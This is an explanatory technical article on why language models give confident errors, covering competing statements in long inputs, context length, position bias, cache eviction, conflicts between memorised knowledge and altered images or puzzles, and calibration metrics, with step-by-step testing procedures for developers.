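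Sentences that gave the river another code caused most of the drop in accuracy. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without such a sentence and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Sentences about other nouns made little difference.

This result needs careful reading because the rivals are worded exactly like the evidence. If one sentence gives the river the code 4821 and another gives it 7305, nothing in the input shows which is right. A perfect reader could only split its probability evenly between the codes. Liu measures loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the right code falls, so with n rivals an even split gives a loss of ln(n + 1). The table compares that figure with the losses Liu measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

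| Rival statements | Measured loss | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

The model did worse than if it had split its probability evenly among the codes, possibly because it put most of its probability on a single code. That code would often be wrong, and the result would be a confident error. Liu did not report the probabilities of the wrong codes, so the results don't show whether this happened. At 32,000 tokens, an input contained about 50 rivals on average, and an even split would account for about 3.9 of the measured loss of 4.76. Much of the fall in accuracy at that length therefore came from a question that no reader could have answered.

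For each model, Liu also took the eight attention heads that gave the evidence the most weight when it appeared alone, and recorded the average weight they gave it in every other input. Across 126,473 trials of up to about 2,000 tokens, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. On two models at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the logarithm of the weight explained about 32% and that of length 2% or 3%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, loss stayed near zero until the evidence's weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

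In inputs without a rival statement, though, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. The main task used models with at most 3 billion parameters and one kind of artificial sentence. Liu did not test whether changing the attention weights changed the answers, so the study shows that attention predicts the loss but does not show that attention causes it.

### Competition in realistic documents

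Real documents more often discuss the subject of a question without answering it than repeat the evidence word for word with a different answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) put such passages, which they call hard distractors, in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They found the passages with a keyword search of Wikipedia and removed any that contained the answer. The rest of each input was either unrelated Wikipedia text or the same few sentences about grass and sky, repeated.

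Accuracy fell sharply when hard distractors made up the first 10% of the filler, and only slightly more as their share rose to 100%. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B suffered 58% of its total loss of accuracy within that first 10%. Gao and colleagues derive the pattern from softmax. If p is the share of hard distractors, the weight on the evidence is

1 ÷ (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

On the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, hard distractors scored on average 5.83 higher than easy ones. Attention weight grows exponentially with score, so each hard token had about 340 times the weight of an easy one. Suppose the filler has the same combined weight as the evidence if all of it is easy and 340 times that weight if all of it is hard, and that the question and instructions have negligible weight. The evidence then gets 50% of the attention weight with no hard distractors, 2.8% when they make up a tenth of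 the filler, and 0.3% when they make up all of it.

Removing misleading passages after a search may help little more than removing passages at random. Gao and colleagues started with about 131,000 tokens and removed misleading passages, or "hard distractors", in one experiment and random passages in another. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens remained. Removing hard distractors worked better only when almost none were left. They recommend searches that return fewer wrong passages, even if those searches miss some useful ones, though a narrower search may also miss the source that contradicts the rest.

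A smaller experiment from Meta supports the same conclusion. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 short passages, one with the answer and 19 that ranked high in a keyword search. They then replaced 15 of the 19 with passages that ranked low. Phi-2 gave the exact answer 52.5% of the time with only the right passage, 24.5% with the 19 strong competitors added and 30.5% after the replacement, which recovered 6 of the 28 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may come from the four strong competitors left in place, as the work on hard distractors would predict, and some from the length of the input. With longer excerpts, the replacement did not improve the exact-answer score of the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

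Competing text can also make a wrong word more probable without stating anything false. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The last sentence makes no sense because she had not eaten an apple before. The models gave "apple" a higher probability there than in a version whose earlier sentences mentioned only pears, so mentioning the word made the error more probable, even though the story said she had not eaten one. Human readers show a similar effect in eye-tracking experiments.

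### Whether length does harm by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that a longer input makes models worse even when nothing in it competes with the evidence. They put filler between the description and the question in familiar test problems, and asked the models to recite each problem to check that they could still find it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, without a mistake, but its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2%.

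That filler consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. Accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler completely, and Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU with 30,000 masked tokens. Larger commercial models were generally less affected. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on school mathematics problems.

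Liu disputes the experiment with masked filler. In the secret-code task, 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points when they were masked but did not lower it when they were unmasked. Masking leaves a long gap between the positions of the remaining tokens, and models are not trained on such gaps, so the gap may have caused the drop.

The objection is convincing for finding a fact, but less so for solving a problem. Liu repeated the masked test on MMLU and also found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. The objection also does not explain the results with essays, since an essay contains no rival answer to a mathematics problem.

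Longer input may harm a model's reasoning for reasons that have little to do with finding the evidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning was 18% shorter when a few hundred tokens of unrelated text were added, and 50% shorter with longer additions. In an experiment with 30 mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. Results so far suggest that competing text causes most of the harm when a model has to look up a fact, and that length matters more when it has to reason from that fact, especially in smaller models.

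### Position and attention sinks

Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. Explanations of this "lost-in-the-middle" effect differ. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) derives a U-shaped pattern from three features of the design: each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, each layer adds its output to its input, and the model encodes positions. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the weakness exists before training begins. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to training on a mixture of tasks, some of which need information from much earlier in the text and some from the most recent text. These accounts are compatible if training strengthens a bias that the design creates.

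The position of the answer now has only a small effect on simple document questions in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested the document with the answer in five positions among 20 documents. The gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. They used 500 questions per language, so a gap of 2 points is about ten answers and could be due to chance. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points. Li and colleagues also conclude that models which reason at length before answering are almost unaffected by position.

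That conclusion does not hold when the surrounding text resembles the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of other problems. When the other problems were unanswered and totaled about 8,000 tokens, moving the problem from the end to the middle lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 100% to 68% and Kimi-K2.6's from 98% to 78%, even with reasoning mode on. When Zhang and colleagues kept the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end, accuracy returned to within 4 points of its original level for all nine models they tested.

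Each result comes from only 50 problems, and a model also has to work out which problem it should solve. But among the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models had apparently often solved the wrong problem, and a reader who saw only the answer could not tell.

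*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes attention sinks, which are positions that receive disproportionately high weights regardless of their meaning. The first token of an input is often a sink. Sinks may be useful because softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant.

A sink can hide competition from anyone who looks only at the weight on the evidence. Suppose the invented example also has a first token that scores 7. The evidence then gets 12% of the weight without a rival statement and 11% with one. Its weight falls only slightly, even though the rival now has as much weight as the evidence. Liu did not remove sinks from the attention measure, so it may measure competition less accurately. A better measure would compare the weight on the evidence with the weight on each rival.

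### Dropping evidence before the question arrives

Attention over a long input takes a lot of computation and memory. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recalculate them for each new token, and this store, the key-value cache, grows with the input. Developers reduce these demands mainly through sparse attention and cache eviction. With sparse attention, each query uses only some of the stored tokens, such as the most recent ones or those that a quick calculation selects. Cache eviction deletes stored keys and values to free memory.

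An eviction rule may have to delete tokens before the user asks the question that depends on them. Suppose a patient's record mentions a penicillin allergy once, near the beginning, and a doctor then discusses the patient's knee with the model at length. A rule that deletes the tokens that have received the least attention so far may delete the mention of the allergy. When the doctor then asks for a suitable antibiotic, softmax divides all the attention weight among the remaining tokens, so the weights don't show that anything is missing. Sparse attention can also miss the allergy, but if it keeps every token in memory and selects again for each query, a later question can still retrieve the mention, whereas after eviction the model would have to process the record again.

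Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, measured the effect of losing text in this way, but cut the text from the prompt rather than the cache. One test, BABILong, scatters simple facts about people, places and objects through passages from books. Arjmandi shortened each input to a quarter of its length, removing either the middle or only text that did not contain the facts.

| Model | Full input | Middle removed | Only filler removed |
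|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

After the middle was cut from the inputs, fewer than 1% of them still contained all the facts. This hurt the strongest models most, because they had been making the best use of those facts. Removing only filler significantly helped the two weaker models and made no significant difference to the others.

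Arjmandi identified the facts by their fixed vocabulary, which is far easier than deciding what will matter in a patient's record, so a real eviction rule would probably score worse than the last column. The scores also do not show whether the models gave a confident wrong answer or pointed out that information was missing. Published tests of commercial systems offer little help. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-input tests in the main results tables for four recent models from Chinese developers and found none. The developer of GLM-5.1, one of the four, did publish such tests of sparse attention, but ran them on a separate model with 9 billion parameters.

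### Whether attention weights explain an answer

Because attention weights are easy to display, developers sometimes highlight the words with the most weight to explain a model's answer. Researchers disagree about how reliable these explanations are.

The case for interpreting attention weights rests on results like Liu's, where the weight on the evidence predicted whether the model would find the right code. Gao and colleagues cite work in which the weight that retrieval heads gave to the right passage correlated strongly with accuracy. Both results concern a few selected heads on tasks where the answer is text to copy, so they don't justify averaging the weights of all heads and treating the average as an explanation.

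A token's attention weight may not show how much it affects the output, for three reasons. A head multiplies each token's value by its weight, so a token with a large weight and a value close to zero contributes almost nothing. If two tokens have the same value, moving all the weight from one to the other changes the attention map but not the output. And in later layers, each token's numbers already include information from other tokens, so weight on the word "river" may carry information from the code beside it.

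Changing the weights is a stronger test than observing them. Gao and colleagues divided all the scores in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9 before applying softmax, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring tokens. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors they tested, although it should have risen if more attention to the evidence were enough to produce better answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change disrupted calculations the model had learned with ordinary weights. In the invented example, the same change would raise the evidence's weight from 96% to 99% without a rival, but the weight would stay at about half if a rival had an equal score.

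Researchers can also test an attention head's effect by switching it off. Takmaz and colleagues used the spread of attention weights to find heads that behaved differently on coherent and incoherent stories. The effects of switching these heads off carried over between experiments, which suggests that the heads take part in a shared mechanism. The weights helped the researchers choose which heads to test, and the intervention provided the evidence about cause. A user who cannot access a model's heads can still intervene by deleting the suspected rival statement from the input and asking again.

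### How to test an input and prepare it

1. Collect questions whose answers a model cannot already know, such as invented codes or prices. Otherwise it may answer from what it learned in training, which can also conflict with the input.

2. Ask each question with the evidence alone. If the model fails here, the cause is not the surrounding text.

3. Add neutral text up to the length expected in use, and keep the evidence in a fixed position. Use ordinary prose on another subject, since whitespace and masking can do damage of their own.

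4. Replace some of the neutral text with rival statements, without changing the length or the position of the evidence. Include a date or source that shows which statement is right. In a separate set of inputs, leave this information out. The correct output there is a report of the conflict, and an unqualified answer is a confident error even if it happens to match the evidence.

5. Repeat the tests with the evidence at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, and record the model's confidence as well as its answers. In an invented result, accuracy is 96% with the evidence alone, 94% with neutral text and 60% with rivals. Length has then cost 2 points and competition 34. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so 400 questions, with a margin of about 4, are a better choice.

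6. Run a paired counterfactual test, which uses two inputs that differ only in the detail that should change the answer. If the refund policy changes from 14 days to 21 and nothing else does, the answer should change to 21. A model that still answers 14 is not using the evidence.

Developers should then clean up the input before the model reads it. Removing duplicates is the easiest step. In the invented example, three copies of the old refund email leave the policy with 25% of the weight, and merging them into one raises this to 49%. The email and the policy still conflict after merging, so a program or a person has to compare their dates and sources to decide which is right.

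Developers should keep the contrary source visible. Deleting the email would return the policy to 96%, but if the email is actually a later correction, the same 96% would go to the wrong answer, and the model would have no sign of a disagreement. Developers can instead write a short note with both versions, their dates, and an explanation of which one applies and why. They should also show the user the original email next to the answer. Some competition remains in the input, so they should test the finished note with the same questions.

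A model can help remove competing text from a long input. Du and colleagues asked models to recite the relevant passages, then gave them a new, short prompt containing only those passages and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. For GPT-4o, on questions about a set of documents, the gain was at most about 4 points. A passage the model leaves out cannot affect the final answer, so the instruction should ask for every passage that bears on the question, including conflicting ones.

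## When a model's memory and its input disagree

A model learns many facts in training, such as that dogs have four legs, and its input sometimes contradicts one of them. The model may then ignore the input and give the answer it learned. It may also make the opposite error and repeat a false statement from the input when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Memory and input compete to determine the answer, as two conflicting statements within one input do, except that users cannot see what the model has memorised.

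### Altered pictures

Vision language models answer questions about images. A vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to write an answer. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models count what a picture shows. Their pictures gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chess positions and game boards. They tested five models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

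All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Across seven kinds of test picture, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the wrong ones the researchers had predicted. The accuracy figure includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, no better than guessing. Without the illusions, average accuracy was about 11%.

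The items in some of these pictures are hard to count even when memory doesn't interfere. A Go board, for example, has 19 lines in each direction. The animal pictures are better evidence because they don't require counting past five, and accuracy on them was only 2.12%.

The models were also confident in their wrong answers. Vo and colleagues ran the test five times with o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 and asked for a confidence score after each answer. Confidence averaged 91%, but accuracy averaged only 18%. Asking again rarely helped, because about 93% of the repeated answers matched the model's most common answer to the same question.

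To find out where information about the extra leg gets lost, the researchers examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the model's internal activations.

| Source of the answer | Animals: four or five legs | Plain drawings: four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
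| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100% |
| The complete model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The complete model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, even though information about the fifth leg apparently reached the last layer. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

The probe is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. An image generator had added the fifth leg to existing pictures, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg. The complete model also did badly on rectangles, where no memorised count applies, so part of its trouble was with counting itself. The researchers did not probe the five commercial models, whose internal values are not public.

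### Whether newer models still fail

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8, on a cleaner set of pictures. They generated 554 pairs of images that differ in one count, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six. They kept most counts small and checked every pair by hand. Each question offered four answers, including the usual count and the altered one.

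The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are based on majority votes of 25 people per image, so a single person would probably do slightly worse. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered images.

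The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the memorised answer. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, that share would have been about 33%. When the models had to write the number themselves, the share was still about 74%.

Models missed removals more often than additions, giving the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed and 22% to 36% of images with parts added. Accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 20% on altered bugs to 82% on altered houses.

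Newer models therefore still fail, but these results do not show how well the best systems can do, because Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in the main test and measured the effect of reasoning on only four open models. Nor can the two studies' accuracy figures be compared to measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the pictures and question formats differ. On the older benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30.72%, o4-mini 20.25% and Grok-4 17.71%.

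### Altered puzzles

A similar failure occurs with text. In a well-known puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the probability that at least two collide is 3/4. In an altered version, all three choose clockwise, so they cannot collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still answered 3/4.

This example comes from *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which presents 149 variants of 25 familiar puzzles. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

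Memory explains only part of the lost accuracy. Some official answers are debatable. In one, a dog crosses a river without wetting its fur because it is bald. The graders marked other explanations wrong, even plausible ones. The accuracy figures also do not separate answers to the original puzzle from other mistakes.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed conditions in puzzles and in mathematics problems, some from the AIME competition. They tested several models with and without extended reasoning before the answer. The table shows accuracy for models whose reasoning users can switch on and off.

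| Model | Altered AIME problems: off | On | Altered puzzles: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 29.6% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% | 20.8% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 46.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |

Only 34 altered AIME problems passed the researchers' checks, so the smaller differences in those columns could be due to chance. The large drops for the Qwen models are less likely to be.

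These models had usually registered the changed condition. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B did so in 97% of its attempts at the puzzles, as judged by a second language model, yet only 38% of its answers were right. In one puzzle the rabbits were permanently infertile, so their number could not grow. A model reinterpreted them as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of reasoning with a solution to the original problem and one to the altered problem. In attempts that ended with a wrong answer, the reasoning resembled the original solution more as it went on. Stopping Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%, so a short limit is not a general fix.

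Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the reasoning model ahead in each of three comparisons. But they compared different models, such as o3 with GPT-4o, so other improvements may explain the gap. Turning reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test of its effect, and the results of that test depend on the model and the task.

### Could the model think the change is a mistake?

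A sensible reader sometimes corrects apparent mistakes in a text. The altered ant puzzle says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which sounds like a mistake because a choice with only one option can't be random. According to one model's response, it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Its answer would have helped someone who had made a typing error.

Jang and colleagues saw this often enough to name it *input distrust*. The reasoning models they studied treated parts of the input as typing errors or mistranslations and solved the familiar problem instead. One puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated that statement as a typo.

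The researchers then told Qwen3-32B in its prompt that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions. Three versions of this hint raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%. Suspected typos therefore seem to explain some of the errors, but most remained.

A similar objection applies to pictures, since a fifth leg may look like a flaw in the image. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%.

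A stronger warning can produce larger gains that are harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, with a hint that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. Accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but most of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model could gain points by answering "five" without counting. The same examples and hint raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 0.2% to 8.3%, and some of its responses expressed doubt that the labelled examples were correct.

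Even when a puzzle probably contains a typo, a model should say that it is correcting it. The answer "If each ant chooses either direction at random, the probability is 3/4; if all go clockwise, it is zero" works whether or not the wording was a mistake. If the user meant the puzzle as written, an unqualified 3/4 is a confident error.

### Repeating a false input

The opposite error occurs when a document contains a falsehood and the model copies it. In a June 2026 comparison, models received inputs with planted falsehoods that contradicted what they had learned. On long inputs, models that use attention repeated the falsehood in 91.1% of cases on average, while state-space models repeated it in 52.9%.

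A state-space model processes text in order and compresses it into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. This may explain the gap even if state-space models are no better at judging claims, because a model cannot repeat a sentence it has lost. For example, if both groups repeat 91.1% of the falsehoods they retain, but the state-space models lose 42% of the falsehoods before the question arrives, the state-space models would repeat about 53% overall.

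Developers can check for this by asking each model to quote the planted sentence. They would also need to ask about true statements the model could not have memorised, since a model that forgets false statements will probably forget those too.

Groups of models can also differ in size, training data and post-training. Post-training often rewards a model for answering from a supplied document, which would make it copy more of the document's falsehoods whatever its architecture. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to train pairs of models that match in size, training data and post-training.

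### Weighing memory against the input

A rule for choosing between memory and input should take into account how often each is right about the kind of question at hand. Always relying on the input would correct the answers about five-legged animals but make models copy more falsehoods, and always relying on memory would have the opposite effects.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has one answer in the model's memory and the opposite answer in a document, so exactly one of them is right. Let m be the share of such remembered answers that are right, and d the share of such documents that are right. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, Bayes' theorem gives

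odds that the document is right = (1 − m)/m × d/(1 − d)

The first factor is the prior, which is the odds that the model's memory is wrong, judged before reading the document. The second is how strong the document is as evidence.

In an invented example, documents of a certain kind are right 95% of the time, so the second factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The model answers two questions, and on both the document contradicts its memory:

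- *Is a certain shop open on Sundays?* Opening hours change, so remembered answers are right only 60% of the time. The odds are 0.4/0.6 × 19, or about 12.7, which makes the document 93% likely to be right.
- *Is copper a metal?* Remembered answers to questions like this are right 99.9% of the time. The odds are 0.001/0.999 × 19, or about 0.019, which makes the document only 1.9% likely to be right.

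The document is equally reliable in both cases, but the model should follow it on the shop and reject it on copper.

In this calculation, m must be the true accuracy of the model's memory, which may be far lower than the model's confidence. If the model is 99.9% confident but right only 90% of the time on such questions, the odds become 0.1/0.9 × 19, or about 2.1. The document is then 68% likely to be right, but a model that relied on its own confidence would reject it. Earlier filtering can cause this problem by leaving a model with a confident memory of something false. Developers should measure m by asking the model similar questions without the document and checking its answers against a trusted source.

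Counting copies as independent evidence can also distort the result. Three independent documents stating that copper is not a metal would each multiply the odds of that claim by 19, raising its probability to 87%. Three copies of one document provide no more evidence than the original, so the probability should stay at 1.9%.

The same reasoning complicates the results on altered images. Suppose one dog photograph in 100,000 shows five legs, and a model's visual evidence indicates the right count 95% of the time. When that evidence indicates five legs, the odds that the dog has five are only 19 to 99,999, so "four" is by far the better answer. In a test where half of the dogs have five legs, the same evidence makes "five" 95% likely.

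A model that relies on memory may therefore do well on ordinary photographs, but that does not justify relying on memory when the model could look more carefully, as people evidently do. If a closer look were a million times more likely to show five legs when there were five than when there were not, "five" would be about 91% likely even for an ordinary photograph. Better visual evidence would correct the error without requiring the model to discount everything it has learned.

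Developers can state in the instructions which source is more likely to be correct, for example that a price list was updated yesterday and overrides the model's memory. If the two sources are about equally likely to be correct, the model should report both answers or abstain.

### How to run a paired counterfactual test

1. Choose facts that the model knows, and write one neutral question for each. Avoid naming the expected answer in the question.

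2. Make an ordinary input and a copy in which one detail changes the right answer. Include removals as well as additions, and have people confirm that the altered version is clear and has only one right answer.

3. Present the two versions in separate conversations, in random order. Record the answer and the model's confidence each time. If the questions are multiple-choice, shuffle the options.

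4. For the main score, keep only the pairs where the model gets the ordinary version right, because a memorised answer can't explain the error if the model does not know it. Report how many pairs this removes.

5. Sort the answers to the altered versions into right, memorised and other wrong answers. Record separately whether the model pointed out the conflict.

6. Divide the number of memorised answers by the number of wrong answers. In an invented result, a model gets 190 of 200 ordinary versions right. On the altered versions of those 190, it gives 100 right answers, 70 memorised ones and 20 other wrong ones. Its accuracy is 53%, and 78% of its errors return the memorised answer.

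7. Report the memorised answers as a share of all answers too, here 37%. If better counting removed the 20 other errors, the share of errors that return the memorised answer would rise to 100%, although the model had improved.

8. Add pairs where the input is false and memory is right, and say in both versions that the source is unreliable. A model that copies every input would get a perfect score on the altered pictures but fail here.

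A developer who then tries a fix needs to test both versions of each pair again. A warning that makes the model answer "five" for every dog would raise the score on the altered versions but ruin the score on the ordinary ones.

### What reduces the memorised answers

The table shows the average change on altered images, in percentage points.

| Change | Study | Models | Accuracy | Memorised answers |
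|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | Vo and colleagues | 5 | +21.1 | −40.6 |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that counts may be unusual | Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Tell the model not to assume from prior knowledge | Vo and colleagues | 5 | +1.9 | – |
| Ask the model to double-check | Vo and colleagues | 5 | +2.7 | – |
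| Switch on reasoning | Alzahrani and colleagues | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Redirect attention to the counted parts | Alzahrani and colleagues | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Removing the background, which for animals meant cropping the picture to the legs, had the largest effect, probably because it made the subject harder to recognise. But memorised answers fell by twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the new answers were also wrong. In the small model from the probe experiment, cropping reduced the share of five-legged animals it called four-legged from 99% to 78%, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 50% to 42%.

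Blurring had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a leg or wheel left in focus still reveals what the subject is. Replacing the subject's name in the question, such as "parrot", with a general word like "animal" made almost no difference, so the picture alone was apparently enough to trigger the memorised count.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the counted parts received 35% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. In Gemma-3-4B, they received 20% more. Alzahrani and colleagues then raised the attention scores of those parts in selected heads, which doubled or tripled their weights before all the weights were rescaled to total 100%. If the parts originally had 10% of the weight, tripling would raise their share to 25%. In some settings, the researchers also blocked attention to the rest of the image.

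The answers changed, which suggests that attention contributes to the errors. However, the gain of 3.3 points is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model. They also marked the counted parts by hand, which a developer can't do for every image that users submit.

Automatic cropping would avoid that work, but a model may not crop when its confidence in an answer is already high. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, but it used them on only about 30% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%. A developer who needs reliable counts should therefore have the program crop and enlarge the relevant part every time, rather than leave it to the model.

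## Measuring confident errors and finding unlisted ones

Developers can confirm a suspected error with a paired counterfactual test. To measure how often a system is confidently wrong, they need a random sample and a suitable metric. They have to search for confident errors that nobody has suspected, because a random sample contains few of them.

### Four measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. Testers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

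ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The result depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 82% confidence and gets 92 right, then gives another 100 with 98% confidence and gets 88 right. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each, and the ECE is 0.10. With five bins, the groups share a bin whose average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero.

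The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model gets the lowest expected score by stating its true chance of being right, which is why Damani and colleagues used the same penalty in their reward. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. However, the score depends on ability as well as calibration. A model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that always states 95% and is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475, although both are perfectly calibrated.

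Both measures penalise too little confidence as well as too much. The error rate above a confidence threshold measures confident errors more directly. It is the share of wrong answers among those with, say, at least 90% confidence. Testers should also report how many answers reach the threshold, because a model that is rarely confident can have a low error rate above it and still be of little use.

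A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every confidence threshold. Testers rank the answers from most to least confident and plot the error rate (the risk) among the top 10%, 20% and so on (the coverage). Suppose the 50 most confident of 100 answers include 2 errors, the next 30 include 6 and the last 20 include 10. The risk is 4% at 50% coverage, 10% at 80% and 18% at 100%. Users who can accept a 4% error rate could let the model answer half the questions and abstain on the rest. A smaller area under the curve means the errors come later in the ranking.

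### How an average hides a slice

A slice is a subset of cases that share some property, and testers measure performance on it separately. In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers, each with 95% confidence. It is right on 96% of the 9,800 ordinary cases but only 40% of the 200 cases in one slice.

| Measure | All cases | Ordinary cases | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 96% | 40% |
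| ECE | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.543 |
| Error rate above 90% confidence | 5.1% | 4% | 60% |

Metrics computed over all cases do not reveal the problem in the slice. Calibration looks nearly perfect, and the Brier score is close to the 0.0475 expected of a model that is right 95% of the time. The risk-coverage curve is flat at about 5.1%, because every answer has the same confidence and abstaining based on confidence cannot single out the slice. In the slice, however, the model's confidence is 55 percentage points too high, and the slice accounts for 120 of the 512 errors although it contains only 2% of the cases.

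Averaging over slices doesn't help much either. If testers calculate the ECE separately for the two groups and weight the results by size, they get only 0.021. They need to report each slice on its own, which they can do only for slices someone has thought of.

### How many cases to label

Suppose testers label n random cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the probability of this result is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is about −e, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

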